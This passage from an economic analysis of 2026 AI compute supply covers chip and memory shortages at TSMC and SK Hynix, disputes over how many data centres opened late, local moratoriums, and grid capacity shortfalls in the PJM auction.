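Nothing close to that happened in 2026. Flight reported in August that the hourly rent for an H100, an Nvidia AI chip introduced in 2022, had fallen 41% from its May peak to a low in June, then risen 20%, leaving it almost 30% below the peak. The newer B200 rented for about $6.17 an hour, slightly more than in May.

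Chip rents recovered over the summer while token prices kept falling. Both can happen because the cost of a token is the chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If the rent rises 20% and output doubles, the cost of a token falls 40%. Providers can also accept lower profits, and customers can choose smaller models.

Flight took the recovery in rents as tentative evidence of elastic demand, meaning that when the price falls, people buy enough more that total spending rises. The August paper also accepted that the price that matters is the cost of a useful unit of work. This weakens the February argument, because automation can expand and chip rents can rise while AI becomes cheaper relative to labour.

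Later figures give weaker evidence that demand is elastic. Kharazian reports that businesses' AI spending rose only 1.65% in October while the average token price fell 21% over about a month. If the two figures cover the same period, firms bought about 29% more tokens, barely enough to keep spending from falling. Xu, in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, reports that Goldman Sachs estimated total demand for tokens had grown about eighteenfold since December 2025, but demand for the most profitable leading models had grown only half as fast. In the same article, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, suggests that demand for computing may be unlimited only when computing is almost free.

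However, spending can stay flat while the load on data centres rises rapidly, because a price drop that comes from lower profits leaves the compute per token unchanged. If customers switch to smaller models, each token takes less compute, so the load rises more slowly than the token count. These figures do not separate the two effects, so they are better evidence about AI companies' revenue than about their need for chips.

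### Agents and head count

Agents could raise that need without any new users, since a firm with 100 employees could run 10,000 agents. If agents worked around the clock without direction, token use would be spread evenly over the week and Sunday would account for about 14% of it. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Most business use of AI still seems to start with an employee at work.

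Any limit that head count sets on token use could still be high. An employee can start many agents on a Monday morning, and all the tokens those agents use will count as weekday use. In the earlier example, where each attempt takes 15 minutes to check, one person could check 32 attempts in an eight-hour day. At five million tokens per attempt, that person would use 160 million tokens a day.

Some uses depend even less on the number of employees. The computing a customer-service chatbot needs depends on how many customers write in. In October, customer service and support departments accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks chatbots may be the reason. For programming tasks that automated tests can check, the number of agents depends mainly on how much work is worth buying and how much computing is available.

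## The supply of AI chips and memory

The amount of computing available depends first on how many AI chips factories can make. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of these chips, but other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture the processors. The chips also need memory from specialist makers. A shortage of either processors or memory delays the finished chips.

### From wafer to server

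An AI chip goes through five stages on its way into use:

1. TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers. Names such as "3-nanometre" refer to generations of its manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer.
2. A memory maker stacks layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor much faster.
3. A packaging plant mounts processors and memory stacks close together on one base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS.
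4. A server maker combines the packages with other chips, cables and cooling in a rack the size of a large refrigerator.
5. The data-centre operator installs the racks and connects them to power, cooling and the network.

The capacity and timing figures below come mostly from Epoch AI, and the 2026 packaging figure comes from the market researcher TrendForce. The wafer growth rates come from a TSMC presentation that an analyst quoted on the company's earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, replied that the plans had since grown.

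| Stage | Main suppliers | Capacity and growth | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers for 2025's chips; planned growth of 25% a year for 3 and 5 nm (2022–27) and 70% for 2 nm (2026–28) | About 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Sales of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025 | At least 8 weeks before |
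| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel | TSMC: 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 120,000–140,000 in 2026 | About 8 weeks before |
| Servers and installation | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | No comparable figure | About half a year from order to delivery for tens of thousands of chips |

In 2025, the four big AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits that year. The designers could double their share of the wafers if other buyers gave up about a seventh of theirs.

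That became much harder in 2026, when most of the leading AI chips moved to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time. The SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, because that figure also covers the 4- and 5-nanometre processes and leaves out the other chips in an AI server.

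With AI's share of wafers at 86%, taking all the rest from phones and ordinary computers would give AI only 16% more. Further growth would have to come from new factories, higher output from existing ones or the 2-nanometre process. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC expects 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027.

Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's. Each extra processor would also need memory and packaging.

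In March, Chiam and colleagues described the packaging shortage as easing, but in July Wei said that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Wei welcomed Intel's competing technology because more packaging capacity elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. TrendForce expects outside companies to add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and the shortage to start easing by 2027.

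Shortages of cheaper parts can also delay servers. In July, Wei reported shortages of chip-testing machines and of power-management chips, which factories make with decades-old processes. AI agents further strain chip supply because they need more general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use the same advanced wafers as AI processors.

AI chips are harder to install than they used to be. By 2027, a single rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA, and a rack can already weigh more than a pickup truck. Older data centres with spare room may therefore be unable to house new AI chips.

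### Why factories respond slowly

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a major upgrade of an existing chip factory takes about two years. The equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install it and raise the share of chips that work. A new factory takes four to five years, including permits and other preparation, while a data centre usually takes one to two years.

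TSMC's own figures are similar. Wei said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. Chiam and colleagues identify cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, as the immediate constraint, because TSMC cannot install more machines until it builds more cleanrooms.

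TSMC expects four more 3-nanometre factories to start production: one in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and a second in Taiwan and one in Japan in 2028. In January 2026 it planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and by July it had raised the figure to $60 billion to $64 billion, partly because equipment had become more expensive. Wei told investors in January that that year's investment would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that it was mainly meant to increase output in 2028 and 2029 (TSMC, 2026).

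Manufacturers also hesitate to build chip factories because they pay most of the cost before selling any wafers, and they lose a great deal of money if a factory opens during a slump. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". Although the AI boom began in late 2022, TSMC's yearly investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

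TSMC plans for less than the total its customers ask for, because their forecasts are a poor guide to how much to build. Wei believes that each customer is honest, but said in July that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if two cloud companies each expect to win the same large contract, both may order the chips for it, and TSMC would then see twice the real demand.

Existing factories can nevertheless produce more than their owners expect. TSMC forecast in January that its 2026 revenue would grow by close to 30%, then raised the forecast to above 30% in April, slightly above 40% in July and 44% in October (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). No new 3-nanometre factory opened in that time. TSMC got more wafers out of its existing lines, converted 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work and quickly increased 2-nanometre production.

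However, TSMC's revenue is growing faster than the number of wafers it sells. An analyst on the January call estimated that its average wafer price had risen by about 20% in 2025. If the price rose as much again in 2026, revenue growth of 44% would mean only 20% more wafers. Computing capacity would grow by more than 20%, because part of the price rise reflects a shift to more advanced wafers.

### The memory shortage

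The memory shortage developed in the six months before the IEA's report of April 2026. It began with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but spread to nearly everything that contains a memory chip, because HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factory space.

HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data, and the ratio is approaching four with the generation introduced in 2026. At a ratio of three, if a factory that makes 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM switches 30 of them to HBM, it loses 30 wafers' worth of DRAM and gains HBM that stores only as much as 10 of them. Its total memory output falls by 20%, even though it still processes 100 wafers.

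The amount of memory in each AI chip is also rising. Rubin has 50% more HBM than Nvidia's original Blackwell processors, and the later Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. The servers need more ordinary memory too. Nvidia's new racks have 1,536 gigabytes for each CPU, up from 512.

Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. If HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it would take up 22 to 28% of DRAM wafers. AI's total share must be larger, because AI servers also use ordinary DRAM.

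Makers of phones, computers and game consoles have to compete for the remaining memory. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the shortage has cut their profit margins and made price rises hard to avoid. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15% in 2026. In April, Wei reported a slightly weaker market for phones and personal computers, though expensive phones were still selling well. Higher memory prices also make it harder for phones and laptops to take over work from data centres, as they do in the Citrini scenario.

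Lower phone sales free up little memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in consumer shipments would free up memory equal to only about 3% of total DRAM demand. They expect shipments to fall, but think memory makers had already planned for it.

HBM used to earn memory makers higher margins than ordinary DRAM, so they had good reason to switch production to it. By March 2026, the shortage had made ordinary DRAM so expensive that its margins matched or exceeded those on existing HBM contracts. AI companies that want more HBM may therefore have to pay more for it in 2027, and each extra wafer they obtain will make ordinary memory scarcer.

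Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary by several years. The IEA expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. The chief executive of SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company said the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani).

SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this, because they will then sign long contracts at high prices. It already has such contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Han (2026) reports in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that manufacturers across the industry had settled much of their 2027 supply by August. That makes a shortage in 2027 quite likely, but it is much weaker evidence about 2030, because factories started now could be producing by then.

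SK Hynix's spending suggests that it is cautious about expansion. It made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in the full year. That is a third more than in 2025, but less than half of that one quarter's profit. The caution may be sensible, since Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the current shortage could lead to overcapacity.

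### Growth despite the shortages

Supply has still grown very quickly. Xu reports that TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier. Its sales for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, grew faster, rising by about 20% in each of the first three quarters of 2026, or roughly 76% in total.

Packaging capacity is a rough physical measure of chip supply, because nearly all leading AI chips need it. The table below uses the midpoint of each published range for TSMC's year-end capacity, and assumes that capacity grew steadily and the lines were always full.

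| Year | Monthly capacity at year end (wafers) | Wafers packaged in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | – |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 310,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 650,000 |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 1,200,000 |

On these assumptions, TSMC will package more AI chips in 2026 than in the previous two years combined. Most chips from those years should still be running, so the stock of AI chips, measured in wafers, would roughly double in 2026. Total computing capacity would grow faster, because newer chips do more calculations per wafer. However, some of the chips packaged in 2026 will not be installed until 2027.

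The IEA tracks large AI data centres by satellite and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. That is a similar rate, equivalent to slightly more than doubling each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

Demand for AI computing has grown even faster than supply, which has doubled each year. Part of that doubling came from diverting wafers and memory from other products. High-performance computing rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third, while smartphones fell from 26% to 21%. This source of growth will run out as AI's share of production approaches 100%.

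### Chips or powered buildings?

An AI chip does nothing until it is in a building with power and cooling. If a company has chips for 100 megawatts but powered halls for only 80, it can run 80 megawatts' worth, and buying more chips won't help. The following observations could show which of the two is scarcer:

| What to look at | If chips are scarcer | If powered buildings are scarcer |
|---|---|---|
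| Unused stock | Finished halls wait for chips | Chips wait in warehouses |
| Deliveries | Buyers pay extra to get chips sooner | Buyers ask to postpone deliveries |
| Older chips | Owners keep running them | Owners replace them early to free up power for better ones |
| Rent for chips already running | High | High |

People often cite high rents, shown in the last row, as evidence of a chip shortage. Chiam and colleagues found in March that the rent for Nvidia's older Hopper chips was rising and that every cloud company they contacted had already rented out its small clusters. This shows a shortage of working computers, which could come from either cause. The continued use of Hopper chips is weak evidence of a chip shortage, because some owners may have kept them running only to fulfil long leases.

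Most of the direct testimony from 2026 also identifies chips as the main constraint. Cloud companies told Wei in January that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. Chiam and colleagues agreed in March, adding that packaging and data-centre power had been the main constraints earlier in the boom. By October, TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power at American data centres, and 张 reports that it was satisfied with what they found. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that even after allowing for power and customers' finances, TSMC still saw more demand than it could meet and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

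These sources all have an interest in the answer. A cloud company that admitted its data centres were late might lose its place in the queue for chips, and TSMC wants investors to believe that its new factories will be full. Investors seem less sure. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because of fears that slow data-centre construction would reduce spending on AI.

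A shortage of data centres could look like a shortage of chips, even if no chips are sitting idle. TSMC checks the progress of data centres so that its chips will not end up in storage, and may therefore make fewer chips when it expects buildings to be late. Its inventory fell from 87 days' worth to 82 in the third quarter as it shipped more wafers, but that figure leaves out chips in its customers' warehouses.

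Chips and memory were probably the tighter limit worldwide in 2026, even if some companies and regions had chips they could not power. Cloud companies' figures for undelivered orders, chips in storage and powered but empty halls would be much better evidence. If chips in storage rose for several quarters while new halls opened late, buildings would have become the tighter limit.

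## How long data centres take to build, and how many are late

If data centres open too slowly, powered buildings could replace chips as the main limit on AI computing. Developers announce far more data centres than they finish, and published building times range from four months to more than four years. Forecasters therefore disagree about how much capacity will open each year.

### From land to running computers

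A large project has seven stages, several of which can overlap:

1. The developer secures land, usually in a place where it expects to get power.
2. It applies for zoning and building permits, and for air-quality permits if it plans to generate its own electricity.
3. It raises money, often after signing up a tenant whose rent will repay the lenders.
4. It orders equipment. Many critical items take more than a year to arrive, so experienced developers order them before construction starts.
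5. Builders put up the shell, meaning the foundations, walls and roof.
6. Contractors install the electrical and cooling systems.
7. Engineers test those systems, and the operator installs and connects the racks of computers.

Published build times differ mainly because sources start counting at different stages. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in the SemiAnalysis post *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, count from the land purchase. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) counts from permits. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, gives a typical construction time, while GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports the range that Epoch AI found among very large AI sites. Epoch AI also allows a standard amount of time for the work that remains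 after the roof is finished.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Delivery | Can exceed 4 years |
| Permits | Completion | 18–24 months |
| Start of construction | Operation | Typically 12–18 months; just over 1 year to 3.6 years at very large AI sites |
| Finished roof | First operation | About 150 days |

The best-known record is for xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, which the company says took 122 days. xAI put the computers in an existing warehouse, so a company that starts with an empty field and has to construct the building cannot expect to match that time. The comparable figure is in the last row of the table, and is about a month longer.

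Even so, the biggest sites are going up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, they go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Goldman Sachs thinks heavy spending could cut construction time to as little as a year.

### How "half" became a headline

In February 2026, Sightline Climate reported that developers had announced 777 data centres larger than 50 MW worldwide since 2024, with a total capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of these projects, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Since construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, Sightline Climate concluded that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open that year.

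The 11 GW without visible construction made up 69% of the total, so that forecast was less pessimistic than the count it was based on. It assumed that some of those projects would be built unusually fast or had started unnoticed.

Sightline Climate analyst Olivia Wang told Axios (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026) that 2025 had been a record year, with nearly 6 GW of new capacity, and that 2026 was on track to beat it. Even if 30 to 50% of the 16 GW came late, 8 to 11 GW would open on time. The firm knew of only nine cancelled projects.

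On 1 April, Bloomberg used the firm's figures for the United States alone, where about 12 GW was due. According to Semafor's summary (2026), the article reported that nearly half of the year's planned projects would face delay or cancellation, largely because of a shortage of electrical equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) described the forecast in its headline as something that had already happened, although its text still called it a projection. TechSpot (2026) presented the worldwide figures of 16 GW and 140 projects as US figures.

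In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported a "recent market outlook" from a firm called Currence. Its figures of 777 sites, 190 GW, 16 GW and 5 GW were the same as those in Sightline Climate's February report. Readers could easily mistake them for new evidence that nothing had improved in five months.

### The reply from SemiAnalysis

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June with two objections. The first was that Sightline Climate's list left out much of what was being built. They calculated from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use, not counting sites that other developers were building for them.

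Figures from other firms support this objection. Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW of new capacity in the United States in 2025, while Sightline Climate counted less than 6 GW worldwide. Part of the gap comes from Sightline Climate's 50-megawatt cut-off. In a research note reported by The Register, the investment bank Jefferies found 24 GW due in the United States in 2026, twice the Bloomberg figure.

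But Jefferies also found that only 12 GW of the 24 GW on its longer list was under construction. SynMax, which analyses satellite images, separately estimated that about 40% of sites faced delays of more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved denied being behind schedule.

The second objection was that most of the "late" capacity never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis leaves early-stage projects out of its near-term forecast and puts them in 2028 or later. In the six months to June, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the big cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for rented ones.

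This stability shows that SemiAnalysis had found few surprises, but the forecast could still be wrong. The firm sells the forecast, advertises it repeatedly in the post, and keeps the site-by-site data for paying clients, so outsiders cannot easily check the 1% figure. Knuhtsen and colleagues blame the panic on estimates compiled from press releases with AI coding tools, but they offer no evidence that Sightline Climate worked this way. Sightline Climate also sells data, so both firms have a reason to present their own count as the careful one.

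Much of the disagreement over how many data centres are late is about which projects count as planned. According to Goldman Sachs, about 72% of the capacity due within the next four quarters has historically opened on time. In May, the bank expected that share to fall to about 60% over the next year and to about 50% for projects due within two years. The implied 40% delay rate for the next year is in the middle of Sightline Climate's range. Goldman Sachs still forecast a large rise in total capacity.

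### Projects that exist mainly on paper

A developer can announce a data centre long before it has a customer, a loan or a power supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the example of Energy Abundance, which announced a 5-gigawatt campus named Data City, with 300 megawatts to open in 2026. Satellite images showed no building work, and the company's website had little except a contact button. In June 2025, APR Energy was still looking for a developer and customers when it announced a 400-megawatt campus in Texas that would start operating in early 2026.

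Real projects can also distort the totals. Cloudburst planned a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, but promised only the first 50 MW for 2026. Some public estimates listed the whole 1.2 GW under 2026, 24 times the promised amount.

The same thing happens on a much larger scale in requests to connect to the grid. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87% of it for data centres. Texas's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the requests as "phantom" data centres. That would leave around 45 GW of serious data centre requests, still more than half of the state's record demand.

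Developers inflate the queue because applying costs little compared with what a delay can cost. Goldman Sachs notes that they often apply in several regions and build only on the best site. A developer that wants one 500-megawatt data centre and applies in five places adds 2,500 megawatts to the queues. When it picks a site and withdraws the other four requests, 80% of the "planned" capacity disappears, even though the developer still builds the one data centre it wanted.

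Texas passed Senate Bill 6 to try to filter out weak requests. Applicants must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and accept that the grid operator may cut their power in an emergency. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed afterwards. The proof of site control probably deters speculators more than the fee, which is only about 0.001% of the cost of a $10 billion campus. ERCOT has also begun to study requests in batches, but BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) found in November that there was no evidence yet that this had helped.

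The national picture is similar. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW of American data-centre projects at the end of 2025, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Only a third were under active development, and the firm's analyst Ben Hertz-Shargel said in *A bend in the trajectory* (Munis, 2026) that many of the rest would never be built. Developers added half as much to the total in the fourth quarter as in the third. Hertz-Shargel attributed this partly to companies focusing on projects they already had, which would slow the total's growth without slowing construction.

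### What had opened by late 2026

First-quarter figures gave the pessimists some support. Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 GW of new American capacity, roughly the average quarterly pace of 2025. To reach the bank's forecast, developers had to add 11.5 GW in the remaining three quarters, or 3.8 GW a quarter.

In a note of 24 November, Goldman Sachs said that American data-centre capacity and power demand had risen by nearly 30% since the start of the year, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). The bank's May figures imply that the country had about 45 GW at the end of 2025, so a 30% rise would add 13.5 GW. Developers therefore appear to have already added almost exactly what the bank had forecast for the full year, and nearly 60% more than they added in 2025. Goldman Sachs now expects 18 GW for 2026 as a whole, according to CFi.CN's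 *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026).

This is the best available evidence on the dispute, and it supports SemiAnalysis on how much capacity opened, the question that matters most for AI. If only half of Bloomberg's 12 GW had opened and nothing else had, the country would have gained 6 GW, but it gained more than twice that. The comparison is rough because Goldman Sachs includes smaller data centres and ones that do not run AI, and relies partly on permits and satellite images to decide when a site has opened.

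It is impossible to tell from the total how many projects were late. To test Sightline Climate's forecast properly, someone would have to check which of its 140 projects had opened by the end of December. Half of them could have missed their dates while total capacity grew at a record rate, because projects delayed from the previous year would also have added capacity.

Suppose developers plan 10 GW for the first year, 15 GW for the second and 22.5 GW for the third, and 40% of each year's capacity opens exactly a year late. In the second year, 9 GW opens on time and 4 GW arrives from the year before, for a total of 13 GW. The same calculation gives 19.5 GW for the third year. Each total is only 13% below plan, even though 40% of each year's planned capacity is late. New capacity still grows by 50% a year, but about four months behind plan. Cancellations would do more harm, because that capacity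 never opens.

The faster building did not produce a surplus. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that the main markets for rented data centres had 10.9 GW of capacity in the first half of 2026, of which only 1.4% was vacant. That is about 150 MW, less than a single large AI campus would use.

The forecast for later years is much less certain. Goldman Sachs expects 52 GW to open in 2028, but developers had not started building about half of it by November 2026. Construction takes 18 to 24 months, so a project due in December 2028 can start as late as the first half of 2027. Many of the unstarted projects are therefore not yet behind schedule, though those due in early 2028 should already be under way.

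### Three late projects

Knuhtsen and colleagues describe three delays in detail, using company statements, public filings and satellite images. The causes were different in each case.

Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, planned a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey. The campus's developer, DataOne, had never built a data centre in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne promised 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year, and it used factory-made parts to save time. The shell went up quickly. Late deliveries from a few suppliers then added two months, and the electrical and cooling work took much longer than the shell. In September, an executive said that the first 50-megawatt building was nearly ready, but images from that month show enough cooling equipment for only half of it. By mid-December, about 25 megawatts were running.

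SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 megawatts were ready in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months instead of the promised four. That was a serious delay for Nebius, but construction was still very fast by the industry's standards.

Core Scientific was building data centres for the cloud company CoreWeave, including one in Denton, Texas. In late 2024, it expected to start delivering capacity across CoreWeave's sites by the middle of 2025. It then enlarged the Denton project, ran into permit problems and had to redesign it because Nvidia had changed its GB200 system. The next target was 250 megawatts across all the sites by the end of 2025. In a mid-2025 filing, the company blamed weather and construction for further delays, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion added to them. In late October, several buildings in Denton still had no cooling equipment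 on them.

CoreWeave had other sites to rely on. SemiAnalysis still expected it to have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026, the same as CoreWeave's own forecast.

The third project has the longest delay. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are building a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, as part of Stargate, the programme to build data centres for OpenAI. They planned to power it with two on-site gas plants. Under air-quality rules, a plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a much stricter permit, and the applications proposed limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 comments, they postponed their decision on the permits by three months and ordered a public hearing.

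Oracle switched to fuel cells in April, which would cut the emissions to about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and the state's land office refused to let the pipeline cross public land. The developers also missed a deadline for approval from the office that protects historic sites. In May, federal regulators opened a full review. The contract had called for gas by August 2026. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

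More money could have solved some of the problems in New Jersey, such as by paying for faster deliveries, but it could not have let the New Mexico project avoid the pipeline review. Large sponsors also change their minds. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that the Stargate partners halted planned sites in Britain and Norway and decided not to expand their main campus in Abilene, Texas.

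### Local opposition and moratoriums

A moratorium temporarily bans new permits, usually so officials can study how data centres affect electricity bills, water and land. No American state had a statewide moratorium when Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June. Maine's legislature had passed a ban in April, but the governor vetoed it, and developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. Four counties in Indiana had moratoriums, none of which had any data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that such measures had almost no effect on capacity due in 2026.

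The opposition has grown since then. In mid-July, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that 127 other American jurisdictions had moratoriums by August. In one survey, 71% of Americans opposed data-centre construction in their area, up from 42% a year earlier. Opponents or officials blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch. That roughly equalled the total for all of 2025.

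These figures overstate the loss of capacity. "Blocked or delayed" covers both a cancelled campus and one that opens a few months late, and many of the projects had no equipment on order. Developers often withdraw a proposal before a vote and try again in a county with less opposition. By September, however, the trouble extended beyond speculative projects. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment as threats even to projects backed by big technology companies.

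A moratorium mostly affects capacity that is still years away. A project that would have got its permits in late 2026 without New York's ban, for example, would have opened in 2028. The effect on 2026 was therefore bound to be small, and we can infer little from that year's strong figures about how much opposition will matter later.

The location of future bans matters more than their number. Virginia and Texas account for 36% of the capacity that Goldman Sachs expects in 2028, about 19 GW, which is more than the whole country will add in 2026. DCD reported that in October a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium. A long ban there would be much harder to avoid than the one in New York, because developers would have to find land, permits and power elsewhere for many large projects at once. Business Standard reports that Democratic wins in Texas and Georgia in November's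 midterm elections could bring closer scrutiny of data centres. That scrutiny may lead only to higher charges or a requirement that data centres supply their own power.

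## Electricity: grid capacity, connections and on-site generation

Parts of the United States have almost no spare power for new data centres, even those with land, permits and a finished building. Worldwide, their demand looks manageable. The IEA estimates that data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of world electricity use given in its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. For 2030, the agency projected 950 TWh in April 2026, and its November outlook has 1,000 TWh. The higher figure equals a constant 114 GW, up from 55 GW in 2025. On the April projection, data centres account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030.

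The IEA's *Energy for AI* projected that the United States and China would account for nearly 80% of that growth. Power lines have limited capacity, so a surplus in one region may not help another. A 1 GW campus running constantly would use 0.03% of the world's electricity, but in an area where demand peaks at 5 GW, it would raise that peak by a fifth.

Large AI data centres also tend to be near cities. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, Kauf (2026) counted 21 under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. They therefore compete with many other customers for the same lines and substations.

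Electricity demand can also grow faster than supply. PJM Interconnection runs the largest American grid, which serves 66 million people in thirteen states and Washington, DC. Data centres already use more than 7% of the grid's electricity. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), a gigawatt of new demand can appear within 12 to 18 months, well before anyone could build a power station to serve it.

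### How a grid operator measures spare capacity

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report, define a grid's headroom, its room for new customers, as

headroom = accredited capacity − peak demand − required reserve

Accredited capacity is the part of a power source's rated output that planners count on when supply is tightest. The reserve covers breakdowns and unusually high demand. When headroom is negative, the operator can connect another large data centre only by accepting a higher risk of blackouts.

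PJM secures most of its capacity through auctions, in which the owners of power stations commit to being available in a given year. In December 2025 it held the auction for 2027/28 and came up short. Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, gives the inputs, and PJM's shortfall report gives the outcome:

1. PJM forecast a peak demand of 164,579 MW.
2. Its target reserve was 20%, enough to limit expected shortages to one day in ten years. Peak and reserve together call for about 197,500 MW of installed plant.
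3. PJM counts the average installed megawatt as 0.772 accredited megawatts. The requirement is therefore about 152,400 MW of accredited capacity.
4. The auction secured 134,478 MW. Utilities that arrange their own supply added 11,299 MW, for a total of 145,777 MW.
5. That left PJM 6,623 MW short, the figure in PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). The later shortfall report has 6,517 MW, because it deducts about 106 MW for customers who had agreed to use less when prices are high.

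For the customers that the auction covers, the reserve margin was 14.4% instead of 20%.

The requirement of 152,400 MW is lower than the peak it has to cover because it is measured in accredited megawatts, which are ratings rather than forecasts of output on the day of peak demand. PJM rates each kind of plant by how much one more megawatt of it would help in the hours when a shortage is most likely, and those hours increasingly fall in winter. The same plants can produce more than their ratings on a summer afternoon.

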